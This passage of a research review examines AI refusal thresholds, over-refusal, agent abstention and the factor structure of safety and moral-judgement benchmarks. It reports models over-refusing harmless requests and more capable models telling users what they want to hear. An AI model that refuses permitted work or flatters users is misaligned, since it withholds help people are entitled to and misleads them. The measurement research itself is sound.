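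System prompts contain instructions about refusing, so they can be expected to affect the threshold. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a change that should not matter, attaching a plain white picture to text requests. They sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench to 17 open models that accept images. Five of the models ran with their reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

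The picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven more lenient. With the picture attached, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused less often, with refusals falling from 61.8 to 29.3 per cent for harmful requests and from 20.9 to 4.8 per cent for harmless ones. Its threshold rose by 0.85 while its separation changed by only 0.01, almost exactly like the step from A to B.

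Separation showed no clear change in 11 of the 22 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. The threshold moved further than separation in 16 settings, but in Pixtral-12B separation fell by 0.75, more than twice the change in the threshold. In the 14 settings where refusals of harmful and harmless requests both clearly changed, both rose or both fell.

Before the picture was added, the models already differed in both numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on had almost equal separation (1.86 and 1.88) but thresholds of −0.93 and 0.19, so Qwen refused 50.3 per cent of harmless requests and GLM 12.9 per cent. The LLaVA version had a threshold close to GLM's, at 0.25, but a separation of only 1.11. Across all 22 settings, more lenient models tended to have higher separation, but the published values of threshold (c) and separation (d′) correlate at 0.46, so each accounts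 for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Further training can also move a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied the decision to act instead of the decision to refuse. They asked models whether a tool would be a wise choice in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They then altered the internal activity of four models to make them more likely to say yes, and trained an unaltered copy of each to imitate the altered model's answers.

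The copies became more likely to act, and none showed a significant change in separation, though for two of the four the results were too imprecise to rule out a modest change. Training on the correct answers did raise separation in all four models, increasing accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, and it brought their thresholds close to neutral. So a threshold can move without a change in separation, but training that improves separation may move the threshold too.

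### Agents that should stop

The same distinction applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single flaw, such as missing information, contradictory instructions or a warning the agent would find partway through. The agent should complete the first and stop or ask about the second. The test measures more than attitudes to harm, since many of the flawed tasks would do no damage beyond producing a wrong result.

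Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 handled both halves of a pair correctly almost equally often (59.5 and 59.4 per cent), but Gemini completed more of the sound tasks (90.5 per cent against 76.5) and Opus stopped on more of the flawed ones (79.0 per cent against 65.4). If every failure on a sound task counts as stopping, these rates give a separation of about 1.7 and a threshold of about 0.46 for Gemini, and about 1.5 and −0.04 for Opus. This assumption overstates how readily both models stop, because agents also fail at tasks they attempt.

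Liu and colleagues also compared older and newer models from the same developers. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping on flawed tasks, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the sound tasks but stopped on fewer of the flawed ones, which is consistent with a higher threshold for stopping. These models would have appeared to improve on a benchmark that scored only completed tasks.

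### Who decides which requests are harmful

H and F can be calculated only after someone has sorted the requests into harmful and harmless. Sorting mistakes lower the measured separation most for models that tell the two apart well. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Its d′ is 3.34. If a tenth of the "harmless" set is really harmful, the measured F rises to 10.8 per cent and d′ drops to 2.52. The threshold also appears to fall from 0.39 to −0.02, which makes the model look stricter than it is. For model A, the same mislabelling would lower d′ only from 1.81 to 1.64.

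Disagreement about what counts as harmful is harder to deal with than error. *RefusalBench* classes a prompt as dual-use according to how regulators and databases classify its target, whatever the purpose of the request. One of these prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused few dual-use prompts but 96 per cent of the openly harmful ones, so its J is 0.132 if dual-use prompts count as harmful and 0.922 if only the openly harmful ones do. The lower figure could mean that Gemini fails to detect the risk, or that it treats the work as legitimate research.

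GPT-5.4 Mini shows the opposite pattern, refusing 42.1 per cent of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7 per cent of the openly harmful ones, which asked for help in making something more dangerous. This is hard to explain as a difference of opinion about which research is legitimate.

The separation score, d′, is a limited measure of values because signal detection theory was designed for tasks with a right answer, such as whether a tone was played. When reasonable people disagree about whether a model should help, d′ measures agreement with the people who labelled the requests. A model that consistently applies different standards gets a low score and looks incompetent. The two numbers are most informative for requests people agree about, where the models' values differ least.

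### The assumption of equal spread

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence of harm follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups of requests. If the spread is wider for harmful requests, changing the threshold alone will change the measured separation.

Suppose the evidence from harmless requests has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from harmful requests has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A model that refuses when the evidence exceeds 0.5 refuses 84 per cent of harmful requests and 31 per cent of harmless ones, for a d′ of 1.5. If the model refuses only above 2, the rates fall to 50 and 2.3 per cent, and d′ rises to 2.0. The model appears to separate the requests better, although only its threshold has moved. This effect could produce some of the correlation between leniency and separation in the study of blank images.

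Researchers can check the assumption of equal spread by measuring a model at several thresholds. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Different system prompts supply several thresholds for each model, but Gupta and Tanwisuth fitted curves that assume equal spread, and they point out that these curves summarise the data and do not test the assumption. Zhang and colleagues added a check that does not assume equal spread. For each group of requests, they compared the number that a model newly refused with the number it newly answered. Wherever this comparison was clear for both groups, it agreed with the direction of the threshold shift. The check supports the claim that refusals rose or fell in both groups together, but it cannot confirm that separation stayed the same.

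Dong and colleagues raise a more basic doubt with a test in which the amount of evidence for each question was known. Models said yes more often when a tool would help than when it would do harm, but no more often when it would help a lot than when it would help a little. A single step at the boundary between help and harm predicted new answers as well as a smooth curve did. These models may have been sorting questions into two kinds and saying yes to each kind at a fixed rate, instead of weighing evidence against a threshold. The formulas still summarise such a model's two rates, but they may be wrong about how those rates would change together.

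### Clarifying questions and partial help

A model can respond to a doubtful request by asking what the user wants, answering only the safe part or suggesting an alternative. The formulas count every response as either a refusal or not, so the result can depend on how these responses are classified. In *RefusalBench*, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each complied fully with 16.2 per cent of the dual-use prompts. Grok refused most of the rest, while Gemini refused only 17.0 per cent of the prompts and gave partial, hedged help with 64.3 per cent. Grok is far stricter if partial help counts as compliance, but the two are about equally strict on these prompts if anything short of full help counts as a refusal.

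Even the definition of a refusal varies within that paper. Both the methods section and the results count direct refusals, but the methods section also counts empty or irrelevant responses, while the results also count evasive ones. GPT-5.4 Mini refuses 31.0 per cent of the dual-use prompts under one definition and 42.1 per cent under the other.

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, so a model that replies to a harmful request with a question scores the same as one that complies, even though it has given no help. System prompts with instructions to clarify raised the share of clarifying responses from 32.3 to 47.4 per cent. Average separation was lower under these prompts (2.28) than under prompts that favoured answering (2.46), and the counting rule may explain some of that difference.

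The judge adds further error. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test, and it sorted the responses without seeing the requests. On 105 responses from the frontier models, its final labels matched those of one human rater 68.6 per cent of the time. The two agreed on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 safe-help responses. The judge labelled 15 of the safe-help responses as compliance, which does not affect d′ or c because both labels count as non-refusal. It labelled another six as refusals, which does affect them.

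One way to keep the information is to give each model two thresholds, one for holding something back and a higher one for refusing outright. Gemini would have a low first threshold and a high second one, while Grok's two thresholds would be close together. This fits the biology results better, but it takes three numbers per model, including the separation score, instead of two.

### Whether a threshold carries over to other tests

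For two numbers to be enough, a model's threshold on one test should predict its threshold on another. Dong and colleagues compared their results with four existing tests of when a model should act. Separation carried over fairly well, since models that did well on the physical questions also tended to do well on three of the four tests. Thresholds mostly did not carry over. Their correlation was −0.01 with a test of when to call a software tool, close to zero with two others, and 0.51 with the fourth, though that last figure was based on three models.

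Yet when the researchers used training to shift a model's threshold, it shifted in the same direction on six other tests, in all 23 combinations of model and test that they scored. Training seems to shift a model's threshold on every test, though the starting threshold differs between tests. Someone who knows that an update made a model more cautious can therefore predict the direction of change on a new test, but not whether the model will be stricter than its competitors there.

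Part of a measured threshold may also be format bias, a tendency to choose one labelled option regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "no" meant the tool was a good idea. For 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no".

Adding a blank image to the same set of requests can change how models rank by threshold. On text alone, MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off had a lower threshold than Gemma-3-12B (−0.69 against 0.48), so it was stricter. With the blank white image attached, the thresholds became 0.16 and −0.21, and Gemma was stricter. Rankings by threshold, like rankings by refusal rate, therefore need to be reported with the test conditions.

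Some models also differ in ways that a threshold and a separation score cannot describe. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 97 per cent of the requests to write analysis scripts and 57 per cent of those to predict protein structures. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused only 47 to 48 per cent of the scripting requests, but at least 70 per cent of the requests to design binding proteins, enzymes or sequences. DeepSeek R1 refused very few requests, and almost all of those were for scripts. Its refusal rates on individual prompts correlated negatively with those of the four Claude models (−0.23 to −0.33).

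## The case for a few dimensions in safety benchmarks

A threshold and a separation score describe only refusal. Two models that refuse alike might still differ in whether they repeat popular falsehoods, reproduce copyrighted text or tell users what they want to hear. A few latent factors could account for most of these differences, so a separate score for every behaviour may not be necessary.

The largest analysis of this kind suggests that models differ along more than one dimension, but only a few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor reproduced 47 per cent of the variation between models on eight safety benchmarks, while three factors reproduced 77 per cent.

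### From eight benchmarks to three factors

Five of the eight benchmarks consist of requests that a model should refuse: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB, which checks whether models still refuse when the writing style changes. The others are OR-Bench-Hard, TruthfulQA and Health-ORSC, which covers over-refusal and safe answers on health topics.

The researchers gave each prompt to each model once and marked the response pass or fail, using the benchmark's own scoring method. They then fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which reduced 5,067 items to eight latent scores per model. Finally, they ran a factor analysis on the scores of the 134 models with complete data, allowing the factors to correlate.

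| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

RMSEA measures how far the correlations implied by the factors differ from the observed ones, and a value below 0.06 conventionally counts as a close fit. CFI measures how much better the factors fit the data than a model in which the benchmarks are unrelated, and a value above 0.95 conventionally counts as acceptable.

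Some improvement in fit is automatic with three factors, because the model has 21 free parameters to reproduce the 28 correlations among eight benchmarks, while a one-factor model has only eight loadings. But RMSEA adjusts for the number of parameters, and the one-factor value is still more than five times the conventional limit.

The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that load on them.

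| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The first factor resembles the strictness axis, since models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. But its correlation with truthfulness is only 0.01, so a model's strictness does not help predict its truthfulness score. The first factor's correlation with contextual harm is 0.65, so the two share about 42 per cent of their variation. On these results, a strictness scale exists but leaves out much of how the models differ. None of the eight benchmarks involves judging conduct or ranking values, so the results do not extend to moral tests, which have separate factor analyses.

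### How many factors the data support

Different rules for choosing the number of factors give different results. Horn's parallel analysis keeps three factors when it uses a factor model and two when it uses principal components. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a factor model allows each test some error of its own, while principal component analysis does not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer the factor-model version because the other tends to keep too few factors. No number of factors they tried gave a close fit by RMSEA, which they attribute to having only eight benchmarks.

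As a check, they skipped the eight intermediate scores and fitted one to four dimensions directly to 5,055 items. They calculated the probability each version gave to the responses of models they had left out. Dividing their totals by the number of responses gives an average probability (a geometric mean) for the response each model gave.

| Dimensions | Average probability of the actual response |
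|---|---|
| One | 66.0% |
| Two | 67.4% |
| Three | 68.1% |
| Four | 68.4% |

Across almost 680,000 responses, adding a second dimension improves the model's fit by far more than chance would explain, though it improves the prediction of any single response only slightly. Adding a third gives a further improvement half as large. BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters, is best at two dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two dimensions but cannot decide between two and three.

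The factors also rest on unequal amounts of evidence, since four benchmarks define refusal strictness but only two define each of the others. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58. Loadings of 0.76 for both would reproduce that correlation, but so would loadings of 0.97 and 0.60. Their correlations with the other six benchmarks help to choose between such pairs, but a third benchmark of the same kind would be a much better test of whether the factor is real.

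The factors' names are also uncertain. A model passes Do-Not-Answer by declining harmful requests, which sounds like strictness, yet scores on it correlate with scores on TruthfulQA (0.52). AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. If AHB measured only strictness and TruthfulQA only truthfulness, their correlation should be close to zero, because the two factors are almost unrelated. At least one of these two benchmarks must therefore measure something more than its factor's name implies.

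Finally, the 134 models are not all independent cases. Alibaba's Qwen series supplies 36 of the original 192 models and Mistral supplies 19, and many of these are closely related. If the models in one family share unusual scores on two benchmarks, those benchmarks will correlate across the whole sample even if they are unrelated in other families.

### Whether keyword scoring created a factor

AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, in which a program searches each response for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Language models or trained classifiers scored the others. The factor called contextual harm might therefore reflect how models phrase refusals.

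String matching misses many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares scoring methods on 200 responses from 32 models. Two people had also labelled the responses. Matching against a list of 31 phrases from HarmBench caught only 53 of the 94 refusals and missed the others mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The trained judge from SORRY-Bench caught 92.6 per cent of the refusals.

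If all models phrased refusals alike, these errors would lower every score by a similar proportion and barely affect the correlations. But suppose two models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, and one uses a stock phrase in 85 of its refusals while the other does so in 45. String matching would score them 85 and 45. The same gap would tend to appear on any other benchmark scored this way, so scores on the two benchmarks would correlate even across models that refuse equally often.

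This explanation fits several of the results. A mixture of strictness and phrasing should correlate with strictness, as the contextual harm factor does. The name "contextual harm" does not fit AdvBench well, since its requests are short and direct, and the researchers' list of benchmarks groups it with the tests of harmful-request refusal. The item-level check cannot rule out this explanation, because it uses the same scores.

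Phrasing is a weaker explanation for why AdvBench and Health-ORSC lack the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench show. If they measured strictness, but less accurately because of phrasing, some of that trade-off should remain. Rescoring the saved AdvBench responses with a language model would help test whether the third factor is real. If AdvBench then moved to the strictness factor, the third factor would be an artefact of scoring.

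Even without the third factor, a single axis would not be enough, because truthfulness would still be almost unrelated to strictness. But the result would be simpler, with harmful-request refusal and over-refusal on one factor and something other than refusal on the second.

### Several dimensions inside HarmBench

Giving each model one latent score per benchmark assumes that each benchmark measures one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using published results for 81 models from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. Models passed 67 per cent of the HarmBench items. The researchers also considered three other datasets from the leaderboard, but models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items in those, which left too few differences to analyse.

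Its 398 usable items include 199 direct harmful requests (called standard), 99 with a longer passage of context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. They cover seven topics, such as cybercrime and misinformation. HELM sends the requests unchanged. AIMS notes that the original HarmBench instead wraps them in 16 methods of attack and uses a different judge. Two language models scored the HELM responses on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave the top mark.

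They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several descriptions to the rest, and tested how well each one predicted the hidden responses. They repeated this with five different splits and scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a description assigned to the actual response. Lower scores are better, and assigning every response a probability of one half scores 0.69.

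| Description of the models | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter model | 0.470 |
| One dimension, Rasch model | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions without names | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three named dimensions: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven named dimensions, one per topic | 0.255 |

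The score of 0.470 makes the single dimension look worse than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should match the responses used for fitting at least as closely. Here it matches them much less closely, which almost certainly means that the software failed to find the best parameter values. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They compared four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions and found that the faster ones can be unreliable when the set of models is small or unusually distributed. Stewart and colleagues used one of these four methods, variational inference.

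Fairer comparisons still favour three dimensions. With the Rasch model, moving from one dimension to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. The best one-dimensional model has a log-loss of 0.322 and gives the actual response a typical probability of 72 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the model with three named dimensions. Stewart and colleagues started each fit from 20 different points, and in every split the worst three-dimensional result beat the best result from this one-dimensional model.

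Seven dimensions predict about as well as three but need 1,363 fitted numbers instead of 1,039. Stewart and colleagues therefore prefer three, though they do not claim to have found the true number of dimensions.

### How much depends on the copyright items

Much of the evidence for extra dimensions comes from requests for copyrighted text. In the three-dimensional description, the standard and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text in training. If so, these requests reveal little about a model's values, and the extra dimension partly reflects differences in what models have memorised.

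They repeated the comparison without the copyright items. Separate dimensions for standard and contextual requests still predicted better than a single dimension in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual response by about one percentage point. The one-dimensional description here used the two-parameter model, which had failed on the full set, so estimation error could account for part of the small gap.

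Another study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that refusals of different kinds of harm vary mainly along one dimension. The researchers gave 61 model configurations 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each. The first dimension accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second, and they treated a ratio above 3 as a sign that one dimension dominates. On a second set of prompts, answered once each, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

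Repeating the prompts reduced the chance variation that can hide a single dimension. When the researchers simulated data with only one real dimension, the first component reproduced 24 per cent of the variation with one response per prompt and 73 per cent with ten. Some of the apparent complexity in studies that test each item once may therefore be noise, but noise does not explain why named dimensions predicted hidden HarmBench responses better.

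The 61 configurations are weaker evidence for one dimension than their number suggests, because they come from only 16 base models, mostly run at several randomness settings. Some configurations of xAI's Grok were also far more lenient than the rest, giving unsafe responses up to 28.1 per cent of the time, while no other family exceeded 11.8 per cent. A few such extreme models can make all kinds of refusal correlate. Language also affected some families in opposite ways, despite the dominant first dimension. Grok models gave more unsafe responses in English (22.0 per cent) than in Bengali (12.3 per cent), whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

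The HarmBench and multilingual prompt results are compatible if refusals of most harmful requests lie close to one dimension and refusals of requests for copyrighted text do not. Correlations among the six HarmBench topics other than copyright are mostly between 0.65 and 0.85.

This makes the problem less serious for the three-factor analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, about as many as remain when the copyright requests are excluded. If they did exclude those requests, treating the remaining items as one dimension was only a mild simplification. The high correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench supports this, since a score that mixed unrelated behaviours would be unlikely to agree so closely with another benchmark unless that benchmark contained the same mix.

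Still, combining each benchmark's items into one score removes any differences between models within it before the search for factors begins. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) holds that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than one competence. The item-level check partly addresses the problem with combined scores because it lets every item load on every dimension, and it also rejects a single dimension. But it uses at most four dimensions, so it could miss narrow ones, such as a difference over copyright.

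### Comparing developers at the same level of refusal

Stewart and colleagues also tested whether one score per model was enough by checking for differential item functioning between developers. This is a difference between groups on a test item that remains after matching them on the attribute the test is meant to measure. For example, a mathematics question about cricket might be easier for pupils who know the game than for others who are equally good at mathematics. If HarmBench measured only a general tendency to refuse, OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal latent scores should be equally likely to pass any item.

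The comparison covered 21 OpenAI models, which passed 86.6 per cent of the items on average, and 11 Anthropic models, which passed 88.9 per cent. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by latent score and compared the developers within each band. For example, if six of eight OpenAI models in a band pass an item and two of four Anthropic models do, the odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, which gives an odds ratio of 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the comparisons from all the bands into one odds ratio per item.

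With so few models, large ratios can arise by chance, so the researchers simulated 5,000 response tables with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95 per cent of those recorded ratios.

| Score used to match the models | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by a second method |
|---|---|---|
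| One score for all of HarmBench | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for the seven topics | 2 | 5 |

Most flags disappeared after finer matching because two models can reach the same total in different ways. Suppose one model passes 40 per cent of the copyright items and 80 per cent of the other items, and another passes 70 per cent of both. Their totals are almost equal (69.9 and 70 per cent), so a single score matches them, and the gap between their copyright results looks like an unexplained difference between developers. A separate copyright score would put them in different bands, so they would no longer count as a matched pair.

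The developer difference in this example is real, but finer matching builds it into the scores used to match the models. Stewart and colleagues warn of this because each separate score comes from the same items they were testing. The missing flags are therefore consistent with developers' models being stricter on different kinds of request, a pattern that a single strictness score would hide. They do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic models behave alike.

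Smaller differences also remain. A looser rule that judges each item alone should flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance. It flagged 94 with the single score and still flagged 50 with the three separate scores.

Another comparison in the audit better supports a single axis. Models available only through their developers' services passed 77.6 per cent of the items on average, compared with 50.7 per cent for models with downloadable weights. Once the researchers matched models on the single score, the strict rule flagged no items. The gap between these two groups therefore looks much like a difference in general strictness, unlike the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

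### General capability as a dimension

A dimension that separates models on safety tests might also reflect how capable they are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, before the recent factor analyses. They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the first principal component, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then correlated the models' scores on this component with their scores on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

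| Safety test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising right and wrong in everyday situations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment of different groups) | 0.33 |
| Resisting attack prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology (lacking dangerous knowledge) | −0.88 |

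Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general capability. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

They were looking for tests on which scores improve with capability, so they treated a negative correlation as a sign that a benchmark was less open to this misuse. But when the aim is to describe how models differ, a correlation of −0.67 shows as much overlap with capability as one of 0.67. In their data, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so this tendency was not independent of capability.

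The TruthfulQA correlation matters for the three factors because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no tests of general capability, so part of their truthfulness factor could be knowledge. A defender of the one-axis view could then argue that the second factor is not about values. However, the models tested in 2024 were much older, and the same correlation may not hold now. Do-Not-Answer also needs an explanation, since declining a harmful request does not obviously require knowledge.

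A more recent analysis, *BenchMIRT* (2026) from the research institute Ai2, fitted an item response model with several dimensions to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the method did not use labels to distinguish the two types. Two dimensions dominated, and Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety.

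| Benchmark | Strength of correlation with reasoning | Strength of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 |

(The table leaves out plus and minus signs, because the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary.)

Stereotype questions in BBQ often require a model to work out who did what, so a low score may come from poor reasoning. HarmBench's copyright items also tended to group with reasoning, whereas its standard and contextual items grouped with safety. This supports the suspicion that the audit's separate copyright dimension has little to do with willingness to refuse.

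Ai2 used its two dimensions to predict whether a model would pass a hidden question, and was right 79 per cent of the time. Predictions that assumed a model does as well on each question as on the benchmark overall were right 70 per cent of the time. However, the ordinary average was slightly better than the two dimensions at ranking models on randomly chosen hidden questions.

The count of two dimensions depends on which benchmarks Ai2 included. A collection of reasoning tests and safety tests is likely to produce one dimension for each. The safety tests mostly measure refusal of harmful requests, so the result fits a single refusal dimension alongside capability. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could reveal other dimensions and that all of its models date from March 2025 or earlier.

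Over-refusal, or failing to answer harmless requests, is harder to classify. In the three-factor analysis, it looks like strictness, because OR-Bench-Hard was at the opposite end of the strictness factor from HarmBench. In BenchMIRT, it looks more like poor reasoning, because the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark leaned towards reasoning, while its harmful prompts were grouped with safety.

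Tests of agents give even less support for a common set of dimensions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89 out of 1), but it recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records in R-Judge as safe.

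Parallel analysis of these scores and two capability measures kept no factors, but with only 18 models, the pool may have been too small to detect one. A small pool can also produce a misleading correlation. In an early analysis of seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with recognising safe records, which seemed to suggest that safer models were more over-cautious. With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues found that a quarter of random groups of seven from the same pool gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

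They did find one clear link, between AgentHarm scores and refusal of harmful chat requests under three methods of attack. The two correlated at 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. Willingness to help with harm may therefore carry over from chat to agents, even if recognising unsafe behaviour and resisting hidden instructions do not correlate with it. The estimate comes from 19 models, and its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled developers instead of single models.

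## Factor analyses of moral judgements and stated values

If strictness extends from refusing requests to judging conduct, a model that condemns cheating more severely than other models do should also condemn disloyalty and disobedience more severely. A factor analysis would then find one large factor, a general tendency to condemn, on which judgements of every kind of wrong load. If models differ mainly in which wrongs they condemn, the analysis should find several factors.

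There is much less evidence on moral judgements and stated values than on refusal. Most published factor analyses compare personas, people or repeated runs of a single model, so they cannot show how models differ. The result can also depend on whether researchers keep or remove each model's average rating.

### Moral foundations and basic values

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, or foundations. The current list is care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In surveys, American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly. A rival theory reduces moral judgement to one concern, perceived harm. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence from people falls between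 the two theories, because studies often find several dimensions that are correlated. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, whose internal representations of the six foundations are distinct but share a common part.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers what people want from life rather than what they condemn. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, describe values as broad goals that guide a person across situations. Schwartz lists ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle in that order, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones, such as stimulation and security, far apart. A high score for conformity might count as strict,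 but it is hard to say whether a high score for achievement is strict or lenient.

### Severity ratings from 16 sets of answers

Kirgis, who asked models to rate scenes of wrongdoing from 0 to 4, also ran a principal component analysis on the ratings. This method finds the direction along which the rows of a table differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on. The rows were 16 sets of model responses and the columns were 100 scenes, so the analysis does compare models. (The study lists 21 models and 116 scenes, and does not explain the smaller numbers.)

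Models from the same developer had similar scores. OpenAI's models, apart from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, were at one end of the first component, which mostly reflected how severely a model rated disloyalty. The second component separated models that gave more weight to sanctity from those that gave more weight to fairness and liberty.

Sixteen rows are enough to suggest that developers differ in which wrongs they weigh most, but too few to determine how many dimensions there are. In a table of this size filled with random numbers, the first component would reproduce about 12 per cent of the variation, nearly twice what it would reproduce if all 15 possible components had equal shares. The paper's text gives no figure for how much of the variation either component reproduced. The OpenAI models in one corner of the plot are also closely related, so they may amount to little more than one observation.

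The opposition between sanctity and fairness needs similar caution, because the method can produce an apparent trade-off. Components are at right angles to each other, so if every scene loads in the same direction on the first, some scenes must load in opposite directions on the second.

Kirgis did not test whether the first component is average severity. The analysis subtracts each scene's average across models but not each model's own average, so a general tendency to condemn could appear. If the first component were that tendency, all six foundations should load on it in the same direction, and a model's position on it should closely match its mean rating. The dominance of loyalty suggests something narrower than general severity, but it could also result from the limits of the scale. If most models already rate cruelty near 4, a more severe model cannot rate it much higher, and its severity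 will show mainly on scenes that other models rate near the middle.

Comparing older and newer models gives better evidence against a single axis. For almost all developers, larger and more capable models moved away from the average human ratings, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. A model that had only become stricter would have moved in the same direction on all five values.

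Correlations between the foundations partly support a single axis. Models that judged breaches of authority severely also tended to judge breaches of loyalty, sanctity and care severely. But care and fairness were not strongly correlated, although the theory groups them together, and loyalty and fairness were only weakly correlated. So there may be a tendency to condemn that covers several foundations but not all six. These correlations are also uncertain, because with 16 models a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The chart's caption suggests that Kirgis may have compared the six developers instead, in which case a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89.

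### Five factors from 123 value words

Moral foundations and basic values both come from research on people. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead built a list of values from text that models had written. One language model picked out statements that expressed a value, and another named the values behind them. Removing near-duplicates left 123 values, such as equity, boldness and punctuality. The researchers wrote one question for each value, usually a request for advice about a dilemma, and another model scored how far each answer supported each of the 123 values.

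A principal component analysis of these scores produced five factors. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the scores for the words in a factor vary together, and 0.7 is the usual minimum.

| Factor | Words with the highest loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity (0.89), empathy (0.89), teamwork (0.87) | 0.96 |
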